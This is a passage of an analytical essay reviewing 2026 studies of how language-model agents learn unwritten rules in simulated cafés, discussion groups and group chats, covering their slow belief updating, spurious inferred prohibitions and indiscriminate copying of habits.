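Li and colleagues had a language model score how close each stated belief was to the real rule, and human raters mostly agreed with its scores. The stronger models' beliefs improved rapidly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the rule and being penalised. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after another agent's, and hardly at all when the other agents complied. Most human participants, by contrast, reported relying either mainly on watching others or equally on that and on their own mistakes.

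Some of this difference is reasonable. A penalty shows that a particular move was wrong, while an agent under no rule might also have made most of the compliant moves. The newcomer sees where the other agents go but not what their tasks are, so it often cannot tell a detour from the direct route to somewhere else. Most programs that infer constraints are told what the agents' tasks are.

But weak evidence adds up. Suppose agents under no rule would use the café's three doors equally often. One departure by another door then favours a ban on the bottom door by only 1.5 to one, but ten such departures favour it by about 58 to one. A model that revises its belief only after a striking event will never use this accumulated evidence. The experiment also made departures hard to count, because the model's memory held only the last ten steps and up to five earlier ones in which somebody had been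 sanctioned. To keep a running count, a model would have had to write it into its stated belief.

Li and colleagues describe one failure as representative, and neither the hidden tasks nor the short memory can explain it. GPT-5.6 Sol had inferred that agents must not move within six squares of somebody from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, the other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. The model retained the inferred rule until step 96, when it was penalised for a move of its own.

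That is about three counterexamples per step, so the model's memory would have held about 30 of them at any time. Even if only one breach in ten were expected to lead to a penalty, the chance of 173 unpunished breaches in a row would be about one in 80 million. These breaches were enough evidence against the supposed prohibition, even without information about what the agents wanted.

False prohibitions were also common in the models' final beliefs. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to break these beliefs down into separate rules. Of Claude Opus 5's rules, 43 percent were spurious and another 29 percent only restated its instructions. The spurious rules most often concerned zones or regions. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly worked out that the queue bent to the left, but also believed agents had to leave by a certain route and keep out of areas around the queue, the doorways and a display.

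A newcomer that makes this sort of mistake, avoiding an area that isn't really off limits, can still pass the tests as long as the area doesn't block its way. Claude Opus 5 could therefore have the best score with a list of rules that was mostly wrong or redundant. In a real café, such a newcomer would only look a little odd, but the mistake would be more serious if a care-home robot wrongly believed that it must not enter a resident's room.

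Training has not yet solved the problem. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same kind. The best method trained the model both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves. This raised the model's score from zero to 13.7 percent, but the model still made almost no use of what other agents did.

### Copying the habits along with the rule

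A newcomer who does pay attention to other people has to decide which of their actions are required. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Room* with a group of language models that discuss difficult exam questions. The established members follow a hidden rule, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol in every message. They share their reasoning with a newcomer only if its last message obeyed the rule. Otherwise they reply "No response." without explaining what was wrong.

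Newcomers with only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when a version of Claude Sonnet supplied the answers. They did better when a model first studied earlier conversations and then edited the newcomers' drafts to fit them. Gemma 4 31B did best in this role, producing messages that followed the rule about 69 percent of the time on average.

The researchers then gave individual members harmless habits that nobody enforced. In one group, the rule was to include the lightning bolt, while individual members had a habit of adding a star, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish". The model inferred that every message must contain all four. In another group, where the rule was to include the star, a model inferred that "velmish" was required and missed the star. In general, the better a model followed the real rule, the more of the irrelevant habits it copied.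 Methods that compared successful messages with rejected ones reduced this copying somewhat but did not eliminate it.

A newcomer that doesn't know which of four habits opened the conversation can reasonably copy all four, because this guarantees an answer and adds only a few words. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a larger downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the members long-winded habits, such as starting with a Shakespearean sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, both the newcomer's accuracy and its obedience to the rule fell by more than half. The researchers take this as evidence of indiscriminate imitation, and contrast it with a 2016 study in which preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside. Indiscriminate imitation seems the most likely explanation, but a symbol may also be harder to spot in a transcript full of sonnets.

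Li and colleagues ran a comparable test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less easily misled. They took eight rules the model had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, either using the same exit or pausing after every move. The model still passed every test for six of the rules but did worse on the two that forbade a door. In one of those two cases, it inferred a rule about queueing and giving way from the pauses.

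This habit should have been more confusing because every agent shared it, whereas an observer of the discussion group could have noticed that only one member ever wrote "velmish". But GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than those in the discussion group, and the researchers had chosen rules that it found easy. A red cross also appears at the moment of the breach and so points to one particular move, while "No response." could refer to anything in the message or missing from it. Still, the two rules the model made mistakes on were simple prohibitions, which is worrying.

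### Group chats

Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, found some evidence that language models learn from watching others. They placed models in simulated group chats with unwritten conventions. In one, friends respond to bad news with dark jokes, and a sympathetic message is out of place. When a model broke a convention, the other members sometimes objected and sometimes made fun of it.

Each model took part in 1,000 chats. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, seeing more examples of the convention before the first breach correlated modestly with fewer breaches afterwards (−0.33 and −0.24, respectively). Four open models showed no such relationship.

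The result is hard to interpret because some conventions come more naturally to language models than others. The models in the study followed a convention of informal address 99 percent of the time, but a convention of formal address only 64 percent of the time. A model whose ordinary style nearly fits a convention will tend to break it only after many examples, and seldom again, even if it has learned nothing from those examples. The calculation also leaves out every chat in which the model never broke the convention, which may include those where it learned most from the examples.

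The models responded more clearly to criticism. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down or apologised after 84 percent of sanctions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 80 percent. Across all six models, the rate was 80 percent after open objections and 61 percent after mockery from the group. The models were evidently worse at recognising implied sanctions, which are the usual kind in many human groups.

### Rules that nobody is seen to break

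All of these tests of language models include sanctions, which an observer of consistent abstention does not see. Li and colleagues included an agent that ignored the rule, to ensure that the newcomer would see somebody punished. To reproduce the International Court's problem with nuclear weapons, they would have to remove both that agent and the red crosses, so that the newcomer saw only a door that nobody used. The orchard program comes closer because it learns without sanctions, but its designers gave it a list that included the right answers.

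Many of the rules also require an act, such as including a lightning bolt, which anyone can see in a message and copy. Messages don't show which words their authors were not allowed to use. A few of the rules tested by Wynn and colleagues include a ban because they require an invented word in place of an ordinary one, such as "drendal" for "and". Models followed these about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent for rules that only required an invented word somewhere. Wynn and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of keeping up the substitution throughout a message, so it may have little to do with noticing that the ordinary word was missing.

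The distinction between duty and prohibition matters less in the café because it has only three doors, so a duty to leave by the left one is the same as a ban on the other two. The choice is rarely so limited outside a simulation. A government that abstains from one act also leaves thousands of others undone, and an observer's main difficulty may be thinking of the one that a rule forbids.

One drawback of arbitrary rules is that they prevent a model from relying on what it has read, whereas people who enter an unfamiliar group can normally rely on what they know and often guess a rule from its purpose. A model that cannot work out why a queue should bend to the left might still realise at once why nobody walks through an operating theatre. The scores may therefore underestimate how well models would do with sensible rules. They are also out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI both had stronger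 models in public use by December 2026.

None of the three tests requires a model to tell a rule from a shared dislike. The agents in the café have tasks and a rule but no tastes. The newcomer loses 20 points for breaking the rule and earns 10 for each goal it completes. It can succeed by predicting penalties, as Hart's outsider does, without considering why the others avoid a door. In a harder test, some groups would avoid the door because of a rule and others because they all found it unpleasant, with no penalties in either case. The correct answer would often be that both explanations fit equally well, and none of the three tests gives credit for that answer.
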